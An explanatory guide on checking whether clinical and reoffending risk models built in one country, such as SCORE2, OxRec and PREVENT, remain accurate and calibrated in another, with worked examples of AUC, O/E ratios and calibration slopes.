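# Revalidating foreign-built clinical and reoffending risk models before local use

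## What it means to use a risk model built in another country

A risk model is a formula, sometimes built into software, that uses facts about a person to estimate the probability that a particular event will happen to them within a stated time. Doctors use risk models to decide who should take drugs that prevent heart attacks. Prisons and probation services use them to decide who should get treatment or closer supervision after release. The people whose records the developers used to build the model are its *source population*, and the people a hospital or probation service then uses it on are the *target population*.

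Risk models are very often used in a different country from the one where they were built. Building a model requires records of thousands of people followed for years, and a ministry or probation service that lacks those records will borrow a model from somewhere that has them. This is reasonable, but some of the numbers in the model's formula describe the population it was built on and may be wrong elsewhere.

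### Inputs, weights, probability, threshold

SCORE2 estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in Europeans aged 40 to 69 who have neither cardiovascular disease nor diabetes. Its inputs are age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, and total and HDL cholesterol. In *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, the SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration (2021) pooled data on 677,684 people from 45 long-running studies in 13 countries. They used these data to estimate a weight for each input, which is how much it raises or lowers a person's risk compared with someone otherwise alike. To turn the weights into a percentage risk, the model also needs a baseline, which is how common the outcome is among the people in question.

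SCORE2 has four baselines, one for each of four groups of countries sorted by death rates from cardiovascular disease. Take a 50-year-old man who smokes. His systolic pressure is 140 mmHg, and his cholesterol readings are 5.5 mmol/L in total and 1.3 mmol/L for HDL. The model puts his ten-year risk at 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk country.

A service acts on a probability by using a *decision threshold*, the score at or above which it treats a person, tests them or classes them as high risk. *Stroke risk in older British men* applied two thresholds for preventive heart treatment: 10%, from the body that writes guidance for England's health service, and 7.5%, from the American heart associations. The 50-year-old smoker's score is below both thresholds in the low-risk version of SCORE2 and above both in the very-high-risk version.

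Reoffending tools work in the same way. OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, gives the probability that a person leaving prison will commit a violent crime, as measured by a new conviction, within one or two years. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, developed it from the registers of 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Its 14 items include sex, age, previous violent crime, time served, employment, and diagnoses of alcohol or drug use disorder. The tool multiplies each item by its weight, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a formula. For two years the formula is:

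$$\text{risk} = 1 - 0.6775^{\,e^{\text{sum}}}$$

The baseline, 0.6775, is the model's estimate of the share of people with a sum of zero who go two years without violent reoffending, so such a person has a risk of 32%. A sum of 0.5 raises the risk to 47%, and a sum of −0.5 lowers it to 21%. When Fazel, Wolf and colleagues adapted OxRec to the Netherlands in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (2019), they replaced the baseline with 0.7810 and multiplied the sum by 0.76. Under the Dutch formula, a person with a sum of zero has a risk of about 22%, ten points lower than under the Swedish one.

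### How two populations differ

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the outcome. Within two years of release, 21% of the Swedish prisoners had reoffended violently, compared with 16% of the Dutch ones. That gap is the main reason the Dutch version needed a new baseline.

*Case mix* is how the characteristics that affect risk, such as age, are distributed in a population. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* applied QRISK2, a British ten-year heart-risk model, with a threshold of 10%. The model put 5.6% of men aged 40 to 49 at or above the threshold, and 99.0% of men aged 60 and over. A clinic with mostly elderly patients would therefore flag almost everybody using the same formula and threshold.

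Some model inputs have no equivalent abroad. For *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention*, researchers in Lithuania ran PREVENT, which the American Heart Association developed from data on more than six million people. The researchers left the US ZIP code field in the online calculator blank.

A model's accuracy can change when it is used in another country, because the two countries may differ in base rate, case mix, measurement and how strongly each input predicts the outcome. Accuracy has two parts, and one can get worse without the other.

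### Whether the model ranks people correctly

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (*AUC*), which many papers call the c statistic. For example, a model might give risks of 30% and 12% to two people who go on to have heart attacks, and 20% and 5% to two who do not. There are four ways to pair a person who had a heart attack with one who did not, and in three of them the person who had the heart attack has the higher score, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

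OxRec scored 0.76 for two-year violent reoffending in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. There is no fixed threshold for a good score. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is hard.

The AUC covers every possible threshold at once, whereas a service works with one or two. At a chosen threshold the relevant measures are *sensitivity*, the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without the outcome whom it leaves alone. For OxRec at a threshold of 20%, the Swedish test gave these counts:

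| | Reoffended violently within two years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 20% or more | 924 | 1,587 | 2,511 |
| Score below 20% | 461 | 3,744 | 4,205 |
| Total | 1,385 | 5,331 | 6,716 |

Sensitivity is 924 out of 1,385, or 67%. Specificity is 3,744 out of 5,331, or 70%. An official may care more about the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. It is 924 out of 2,511, or 37%, so the other 63% did not reoffend violently in that time. The developers of OxRec reject its use for preventive detention because they consider its accuracy for any one individual low. They recommend using it to choose whom to offer help that does no harm, such as treatment for drug use.

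The positive predictive value also falls with the base rate. If sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in Sweden but 100 in every 1,000 released prisoners reoffend violently, the tool flags 67 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900. Only about one in five of the people it flags then reoffends violently.

Lowering a threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. In the study of stroke in older British men, models using the two standard treatment thresholds flagged 99% of the men who had strokes. They also flagged 97 to 98% of the men who did not, a specificity of 2 to 3%.

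### Whether the stated risks are true

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about ten in every hundred have the outcome. The simplest check is the *O/E ratio*, the number of outcomes observed divided by the number expected, which is the sum of everyone's predicted probabilities. A value of 1 means that the model is right on average. Some papers report the inverse, E:O, including *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, which tests OxRec. An O/E of 0.5 is an E:O of 2.

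A model can rank perfectly and fail this check badly. Take 100 people, ten of whom will have a heart attack. A model puts each of those ten at 56% and each of the other ninety at 16%. Every person who has a heart attack scores higher than every person who does not, so the AUC is 1. But the predictions add up to 20 heart attacks, 5.6 from the ten and 14.4 from the ninety. The O/E ratio is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, and on average the stated risks are twice too high. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the clinic treats all 100 people, ninety of them for nothing. Now halve every prediction, to 28% and 8%. The order and the AUC stay the same, the O/E ratio becomes 1, and the threshold picks out exactly the ten. (Real models never separate people this cleanly, and even 28% is too low for people who all had heart attacks.)

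The error affects any decision that depends on the size of the predicted risk. A fixed threshold sends too many people to treatment or supervision, and a ministry that plans beds from the expected total plans for twice as many as it needs. The error also harms patients when a doctor tells them the figure. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of couples considering IVF, to whom an overstated chance of a live birth gives false hope. The error does not affect decisions that depend only on how people are ranked. If a probation service gives ten places on a treatment programme to the ten people with the highest scores, doubling every score does not change who gets a place.

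The same paper describes a real test of two ten-year heart-risk models on two million British patients. One was QRISK2, and the other was a version of the Framingham model, named after the Massachusetts town whose residents supplied the original data. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, and a buyer who compared only AUCs would have chosen Framingham. But Framingham overstated the risk, so using it would have led to overtreatment. At a threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

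A model can have an O/E ratio of 1 and still predict the wrong risk for both low-risk and high-risk people. Suppose it puts 100 people at 5% and another 100 at 40%, and that 10 people in the first group and 35 in the second have the outcome. The model predicted 45 outcomes and 45 occurred, but the first group's observed risk was 10%, twice the prediction, and the second group's was 35%, below the prediction. The *calibration slope* detects this by comparing observed and predicted gaps in risk on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). On that scale, the gap between the two groups is 1.58 for observed risk and 2.54 for predicted risk, so the slope is 1.58/2.54, or 0.62. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together.

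The O/E ratio and the slope both need checking, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack and found an O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. A second model they tested, for the return of breast cancer, had an acceptable slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27, meaning about a quarter more women relapsed than it predicted.

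### What "validated" means

Developers usually begin with *internal validation*, which tests the model on the population that supplied its data and corrects for the resulting overestimate of its performance. *External validation* tests the finished model on people whose data were not used to build it. *Local validation* is external validation on the population where the model will be used.

Only a local validation directly tests whether a model works where it will be used, and a supplier's brochure may not distinguish it from an external validation. The 2016 OxRec paper reports an external validation on 10,226 people released from Swedish prisons, whom the researchers had set apart by where in Sweden they lived. For the Netherlands, this was evidence from another country. The Dutch study was a local validation for the Netherlands, and *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released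 From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, which followed 970 people, was one for Tajikistan.

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that a model can only be valid for a stated population and setting, so they would not call one "validated" without naming both. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals, so a London hospital that wants to use the same model needs a new test on London patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, add that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

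Tests in other countries are still some evidence that a model will work locally. Riley and colleagues argue that the more populations a model has performed well in, the more likely it is to work in an untested one. A test is stronger evidence when the two places are more alike. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared models for surgical patients and found that models from groups whose outcomes were more like the target group's had smaller calibration errors, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.74 in two sets of patients. It concludes that good calibration in one outside group does not guarantee good calibration in another.

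### Who does the checking, and what they can ask for

The *developer* builds the model and may also supply it, though a software company often does that instead. The *regulator* decides whether a product may go on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation whose staff act on the scores. "The deploying jurisdiction" can therefore mean several offices at once, with different powers over the supplier.

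A health ministry, or the guideline body it relies on, typically chooses one model and one threshold for a whole country. It should ask for the complete formula, including the baseline, and for the right to put national figures into it. The SCORE2 group designed its model so that a country with its own disease rates by age and sex can do this. A regulator can make approval depend on evidence, and should not accept an AUC alone. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to evidence for these products, lists the calibration slope and the O/E ratio alongside the AUC.

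Hospitals tend to receive a model as finished software. Riley and colleagues observe that some machine-learning models exist only as a program or on the developer's server, so a hospital cannot recompute the scores itself. The best time for it to negotiate is before it signs, when it can insist on testing the software on its own past patients' data and on being told of every version change. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before using it in any specific location, and want developers to make models available for independent testing.

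A probation service needs all of this, plus the exact definition of the outcome. In OxRec, "violent reoffending" means a new conviction for a violent crime, and the Swedish list of violent crimes includes threats, intimidation and indecent exposure. The service can check OxRec itself because the formula is public and the online calculator is free. Other jurisdictions buy their tools from commercial firms and have to write this kind of access into the contract.

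The deployer also has the local records that the supplier needs. The data for the Dutch test of OxRec came from the justice ministry's research centre, the national statistics office and the probation service's own database. No foreign developer could have assembled them alone. In the Dutch paper, Fazel and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, services were applying risk tools to new populations without any recalibration, and urged other jurisdictions to review how their own tools perform.

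The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a bad enough result at any step can be reason to reject the model. The deployer starts with the published validations and looks for populations like its own. Next it compares its inputs, outcome definitions and software with the developer's. Until it has local outcomes, it estimates accuracy from what it knows about its population. Once it has them, it measures accuracy directly. It uses the result to decide whether to keep the model as it is, recalibrate it (correct the level or spread of the predictions), refit it (estimate the weights again on local data) or reject it, and then where to set the threshold. A silent trial follows, in which the software scores live cases but decision-makers do not see the scores. After launch, the deployer monitors the model for as long as it is in use. It keeps the results of every step, because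 a regulator or a court may ask for them.

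## Why accuracy changes when a model is moved

OxRec's AUC was 0.76 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The lower figure could mean that the Swedish weights are wrong for Dutch prisoners, or that Dutch prisoners resemble one another more closely than Swedish prisoners do, which would make them harder for any model to rank. A deployer reading foreign validations has to tell these explanations apart, because only the first calls for correcting the weights.

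*Transportability* concerns whether a result from the source population holds in the target population, and under what assumptions. A model's accuracy can change when the two populations differ in case mix, base rate, how staff measure the inputs, how the outcome is defined, or the treatment or supervision that people receive. Differences in case mix or base rate can lower the AUC or worsen the calibration of a model even if its weights are good. The other three differences change the relationship between inputs and outcome.

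### Case mix

Suppose the risk of some outcome is 5% for every young person and 20% for every old person, in every country, and a model gives each person the correct figure. Its developers test it on equal numbers of young and old people. Another country then uses it on a population that is 95% old.

| | Source population | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 1,000, of whom 50 have the outcome | 100, of whom 5 have the outcome |
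| Old people | 1,000, of whom 200 have the outcome | 1,900, of whom 380 have the outcome |
| Outcomes predicted | 250 | 385 |
| Outcomes observed | 250 | 385 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The AUC compares pairs of people, one with the outcome and one without, and counts a tied score as half a success. In the source population, the person with the outcome has the higher score in 43% of pairs, and 47% of pairs tie, which gives an AUC of 0.67. In the target population, nearly everyone is old, so 93% of pairs tie and the AUC drops almost to chance.

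Every predicted risk is still correct, and refitting the model would gain nothing because no better weights for age exist. But the low AUC matters to a service that can treat only some of these people, because the model gives it almost no help in choosing whom to treat.

In real validations, case mix is one of several causes of a change in accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from case mix. The new data came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary clinics see.

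### Base rate

A positive result on a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% means a higher risk of disease where the disease is more common. If 20% of a clinic's patients have the disease, then among 1,000 patients, 180 of the 200 ill people and 240 of the 800 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 43% risk of having it (180 out of 420). If 5% have the disease, 45 of the 50 ill people and 285 of the 950 healthy people test positive, and the risk is only 14%.

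The AUC of this test is 0.80 in both places, but the stated risks would be too high overall in the second. Software that kept the first clinic's figures, 43% after a positive result and 3% after a negative one, would predict about 165 cases per 1,000 people there, when the actual number is 50. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) would be 0.30.

Base rates of reoffending vary widely between countries. *Criminal recidivism rates globally* (Yukhnenko, Farouki and Fazel, 2023) reports two-year reconviction rates for released prisoners ranging from 17.6% in Norway to 54.9% in Australia. Neighbouring countries can differ too. Sweden's rate was 32% for people released in 2018.

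Differences in case mix explain part of such a gap. In the same review, people sentenced for property crime reoffended at about one and a half times the rate of people sentenced for violence, so a prison system with a larger share of people sentenced for property crime will have a higher base rate. A model that includes offence type as an input accounts for this, but not for differences that none of its inputs reflect, such as how much crime the police detect and prosecutors pursue. Yukhnenko and colleagues suspect that Norway's low figure is partly due to low rates of recorded non-violent crime.

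### Which measure holds, and when

The move changed the AUC but not the calibration in the first example, and the calibration but not the AUC in the second. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that which measure changes depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. The proof uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *E* is the setting (a country or a hospital), *X* the inputs and *Y* the outcome.

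| Diagram | Typical use | Example | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → X → Y | Prognosis | Age and cholesterol lead to a later heart attack | Holds | Changes |
| E → Y → X | Diagnosis | A heart attack now causes chest pain and an abnormal heart trace | Changes | Holds |
| E → Z, with Z → X and Z → Y | Some prognosis | Smoking (Z) causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer | Changes | Changes |

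The first diagram has no arrow directly from the setting to the outcome, so the country affects a person's risk only through the inputs. Two people with the same age and cholesterol therefore have the same risk wherever they live. A prediction that was right in one country is also right in the other, and the model stays calibrated. The AUC can still change because it also depends on the mix of ages and cholesterol levels, which differs between the countries.

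In the second diagram the setting changes only how common the disease is. Ill people have the same spread of symptoms and test results everywhere, and so do healthy people. Sensitivity looks only at the ill and specificity only at the healthy, so neither moves, and nor does the AUC. The risk that goes with a given result does move. (Van Amsterdam calls both changes shifts in "case mix". In the diagnostic one, the thing that shifts is the base rate.)

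The proofs need further assumptions. For calibration to hold, the model must be perfectly calibrated in the source population for every combination of inputs, and every kind of person in the target population must also appear in the source population. A model that was slightly miscalibrated for old people will look worse calibrated on average in a country with an older population. For discrimination to hold, the inputs must have the same distribution among ill people in both populations, and the same must be true among healthy people.

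Both measures can change under the third diagram. If one country has fewer smokers, yellow fingers become rarer among people with and without lung cancer, and the lung cancer risk associated with yellow fingers changes too. The same happens under either of the first two diagrams if the setting also has a direct arrow to the last variable in the chain.

The prognostic half of the result failed for a diabetes model. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, tested a formula that estimates the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index and two blood tests. It was built on 11,564 Chinese adults, and they applied it to 15,464 people in a Japanese hospital's check-up programme. The AUC was 0.89, higher than the 0.77 its developers had reported, but the formula predicted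 about twice as many cases as occurred (O/E ratio 0.47). New diabetes was less than a third as common in the Japanese data, and the four inputs did not account for the gap. Correcting the baseline brought the O/E ratio to 1.02. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* similarly attributes the uneven calibration of its surgical models to unmeasured factors and differences in standards of care.

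The diagnostic half can fail too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. One likely reason is that hospital patients have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. At the other centres, 10% had a malignant tumour and the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Many diagnostic models also include age, which is a cause of disease rather than an effect, so they fit neither of the first two diagrams cleanly.

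Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The theory predicts that AUC should change more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. As predicted, the variance of the change was about eight times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This is weak support, though, because only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models and the data did not include calibration. The result is best used to decide which measure to worry about first.

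### How staff measure the inputs

A risk model uses a blood pressure value the same way however it was measured. In a research study, that value is often the average of several readings taken under standard conditions, but in a busy clinic it may be one reading from whatever device is available.

In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated what happens when a predictor is measured differently where a model is developed and where it is used. When the local measurement was noisier than the developer's, the AUC of a model with one input fell from 0.75 to 0.66 on average, and the median calibration slope fell to 0.38. The slope falls because the model's weight was estimated from precise measurements. For example, a blood pressure gap of 20 mmHg between two people is mostly real in the developer's data, but much of it is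 noise in the local data, so the true difference in risk is smaller than the model predicts.

When local readings were more precise than the developer's, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the median calibration slope was 3.1, meaning that predictions were far too close together. A device that reads too high by a constant amount overstates everyone's risk without changing the AUC. These effects were largest in single-input models and smaller when staff measured a second input the same way in both places.

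Sometimes the loss of accuracy is slight. Luijken, Song and Groenwold estimated what would happen to the diabetes model if patients reported their own height and weight. The AUC hardly changed, but in extreme cases the average predicted risk was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Since that risk was only around 1%, they thought it unlikely that any clinical decision would change.

Inputs that depend on judgement are harder to reproduce. To calculate the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, doctors must judge whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors agree only moderately on this. They also cite a study in which 40 clinicians examined women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients each clinician recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, partly because clinicians disagreed about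 what counted as hormonal therapy.

Machine-learning models can base their predictions on a hospital's routines as well as its patients' condition. One model for finding hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients matched on age, sex and similar traits, as well as on the scanner used and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent performance came from patient traits and hospital routines associated with fractures, and those routines may be quite different at another hospital.

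Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 patients at one institution to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Adding trends in the patients' measurements improved predictions for later patients there and for 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, where the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82. Adding the timing and frequency of the measurements helped at the original institution but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. Models trained on many hospitals still benefited from timing and frequency data when Pike moved them to the single institution. A buyer can reasonably ask how many hospitals supplied the training data, as well as how many patients.

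Analysts can give more weight to source patients who resemble local ones. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) survey this and other methods for improving transportability in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. Reweighting corrects only for case mix. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a sepsis model moved to a site that measures vital signs differently. Reweighting the patients is the wrong fix there, and the site has to bring its measurements into line with the developer's.

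### How the records define the outcome

In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) counted cardiovascular events among 302,670 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. They applied the definitions used by SCORE2, PREVENT and QRISK3 (the successor to QRISK2) to the same people. These definitions differ over conditions such as heart failure and brief, stroke-like attacks. Within ten years, 1.55% of the women had an event as SCORE2 defines it, and 4.24% had one as QRISK3 defines it. For men, the figures were 3.65% and 8.45%.

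The outcome definition barely affected how well SCORE2 ranked people by risk. Its AUC for women was 0.73 on its own definition and 0.71 on QRISK3's. The definition had a large effect on calibration. SCORE2 slightly overstated risk on its own definition and understated it on QRISK3's, especially for people over 60. A ministry that tested SCORE2 against hospital records coded in the QRISK3 manner would conclude that the model understated risk, when the difference came from counting different events.

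The same problem is worse for reoffending, because a person who is arrested may or may not be convicted and imprisoned. *A systematic review of criminal recidivism rates worldwide* found two-year reoffending rates of 26 to 60% when measured by re-arrest, 20 to 63% by reconviction and 14 to 45% by return to prison. Fazel and colleagues also found mismatched definitions when they tested OxRec on Dutch records.

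### What treatment or supervision people receive

A predicted risk is based on what happened to similar people, given the care they received in their time and place. The developers of QRISK3 ignored the statins that some patients began taking during follow-up. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out that a person may therefore have a low score because similar people later started treatment. In a country where doctors prescribe fewer statins, that person's real risk would be higher than the score.

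Researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, and a model put those with asthma at low risk of dying, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. A health system that had few intensive-care beds, or that sent these patients home because of their scores, would see more of them die than the model predicted.

Treatment can also distort a model's weights. PREDICT, a New Zealand heart-risk model, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes a 15% risk if she takes blood-pressure drugs and an 11% risk if she does not, with all other inputs equal. The risk is higher because the drugs identify people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not record, and not because the drugs cause harm. The weight on treatment therefore depends on whom New Zealand's doctors treat, and a country with different prescribing habits needs a different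 weight.

Changes in care can worsen a model's calibration even while it still ranks patients well. Van Calster and colleagues report how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Patients were getting older, and surgeons may have been more willing to operate as anaesthesia and aftercare improved.

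The same reasoning applies to probation. OxRec's Swedish figures describe people released into Swedish services. If another country offers less help with drug use after release, people with the same answers to OxRec's questions may reoffend more often. Close supervision might prevent crimes, or it might raise the recorded rate because officers notice more. Acting on a model's scores also changes care. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can harm patients and still have a good AUC after launch.

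### Reading a changed AUC or O/E ratio

A model's AUC can fall because the local population is more uniform, because the inputs predict less well there, or both. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses two benchmarks to separate these causes. The *model-based AUC* is the AUC the model would have locally if its predicted probabilities were correct. Analysts calculate it by simulating outcomes from those probabilities, so they need local inputs but no local outcomes. The *refitted AUC* is the AUC after the model's weights are re-estimated on local data, and it shows roughly the best that the same inputs can do there.

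In one simulation, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in a less varied population. The model-based AUC was 0.89, so nearly all of the fall came from case mix, and the weights were fine. In another, the AUC stayed at 0.92 even though the input's true weight was a third smaller than the model's, because the population was more varied. The model would have reached 0.96 with the correct weight, and its calibration slope without that correction would be about 0.67.

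The same thing happens with real patients. Nieboer and colleagues built a model to predict death within six months of a brain injury, with an AUC of 0.71, and tested it on 14 other sets of patients. In one set the AUC was 0.68 against a model-based value of 0.69, which suggests that the drop came from case mix. In another it was 0.69 against 0.77, which suggests wrong weights. The observed AUCs alone would not have distinguished the two cases. A statistical test based on the change in AUC did not flag ten of the 14 sets, but Nieboer and colleagues found that wrong weights had a substantial influence in eight of those ten.

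Van Amsterdam argues that a model has passed a harder test when one performance measure holds steady and the other changes than when both hold steady, because two steady measures suggest that the settings hardly differed. This is a useful caution when a brochure reports identical results. But a steady AUC can also hide two changes that cancel out, so before relying on one, the deployer should ask for the spread of predicted risks in each population or for the model-based AUC.

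A poor O/E ratio shows that the predicted risks were wrong on average for the people in the test, but not why. An O/E of 0.5 might come from a lower base rate, a narrower definition of the outcome, a device that reads high, or better treatment. A new baseline would correct the average in all four cases, but if the device is at fault, it is better to fix the device, because a baseline fitted to faulty readings will be wrong again once the device is replaced.

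An O/E ratio near 1 can mislead in the same way. In UK Biobank, PREVENT overestimated risk when events were counted by its own definition. Its predictions matched the observed figures best under QRISK3's much wider definition, because the extra events offset the overestimate. Kastrati and colleagues note that the volunteers were healthier than the British public, so some of the apparent overestimate comes from the sample. A ministry that lowered the model's baseline to fit these volunteers would underestimate risk for everyone else.

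## What published validations of clinical models show across countries

A hospital or ministry that wants to use a model built elsewhere should first find out how it did when other people tested it. Most models have never had such a test. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 109 papers from 1995 to 2020, each presenting a new clinical model, and searched for later papers that cited them. They found that researchers had tested 18 of the 109 models (17%) on new people. Only ten of the 18 had a test by a team that shared no author with the original paper.

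Some clinics use models that have not been tested since publication. In a survey answered by the developers of 34 models, half said that clinicians had used their model in practice. Of those 17 models, four had an external validation after publication, and none had a published study of whether using it improved care. Fewer than a third of developers replied, so the survey cannot establish how many models are in use overall. Models whose papers gave a formula, chart or score that others could apply received their first test after publication at about four times the rate of other models. Outsiders have probably never checked a secret formula, so buyers have reason to be wary of one.

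### Reading a validation study

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. The list covers completeness only, and a paper can report a badly designed study in full. (*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way of scoring how completely a paper follows it.)

Readers can judge a study's design with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, describes what each domain covers. Under predictors, for example, the reviewer checks that clinicians would have every input when they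 need the score.

The tool rates a test of a finished model separately for *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in the study make the reported accuracy wrong, and *applicability*, how well the study matches the reader's own patients and purpose. A flawless test of a heart-risk model in Norway would have a low risk of bias but might still apply poorly to Tajikistan.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rates a domain at high risk of bias if the answer to any question in it is "no" or "probably no". This is a severe rule, and Moons and colleagues note that reviews over two decades have found most published models to be of poor quality. A buyer will learn more from which question got the "no" than from the overall rating.

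The table pairs what TRIPOD+AI tells authors to report with the commonest reasons to doubt a foreign result.

| | What the paper should report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People | Source of the data, who was eligible, number and location of centres | Research volunteers or trial participants stand in for ordinary patients |
| Dates | Start and end of recruitment, end of follow-up | Follow-up is shorter than the period the model covers, or care has changed since |
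| Outcome | Definition, time span, method of assessment | The definition differs from the developers' |
| Numbers | People and outcomes in each analysis, and a reason for the sample size | Fewer than 100 outcomes |
| Missing data | How the analysts filled or dropped the gaps | Their method pushes everyone's risk the same way |
| Accuracy | Every measure used, with confidence intervals, and results for key subgroups | An AUC without any measure of calibration |
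| Interests | Funding and competing interests | Only the developers or the supplier have tested the model |

The number of outcomes matters more than the number of people. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of the two groups, those with the outcome and those without. The reason is easy to see with the O/E ratio. If a study observed *O* outcomes and the outcome is fairly rare, a rough 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

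$$k = e^{1.96/\sqrt{O}}$$

With 60 outcomes *k* is 1.29, so a measured O/E of 1.00 is compatible with a true O/E between 0.78 and 1.29. With 200 outcomes the range narrows to 0.87 to 1.15.

TRIPOD+AI also requires papers to compare the people in the test data with those in the development data on the main predictors and the outcome. The resulting table is the most useful in the paper for a reader in another country, who can add a column for the local population and see which group it resembles more.

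### PREVENT and SCORE2 across regions

In *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*, published in May 2026, Neuen, Major and colleagues combined data from 44 cohorts (groups of people followed over time) and 18 randomised trials. They tested PREVENT on 6.4 million people, of whom 293,737 had an event as PREVENT defines it, and SCORE2 on 5.4 million, of whom 258,086 had an event as SCORE2 defines it. The two models did about equally well on discrimination and calibration, with "generally good performance across regions". They conclude that the results support using either model in diverse settings.

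There were enough events that chance is not a concern. The follow-up is a weaker point because it averaged only 5.1 years and both models predict ten-year risk, so much of the evidence covers only the first half of that period.

For a ministry outside Europe and North America, the bigger difficulty is how the study groups countries. It divides its data into North America, Europe, "Asia/other" and multi-region trials. Every cohort from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania therefore shares one category, and good average performance there is weak evidence that the model works well in Ghana or Peru. The trials do not fill this gap, because they contributed only 53,002 people, less than 1% of the total, according to NYU Langone Health's *New heart disease risk prediction tool validated globally*.

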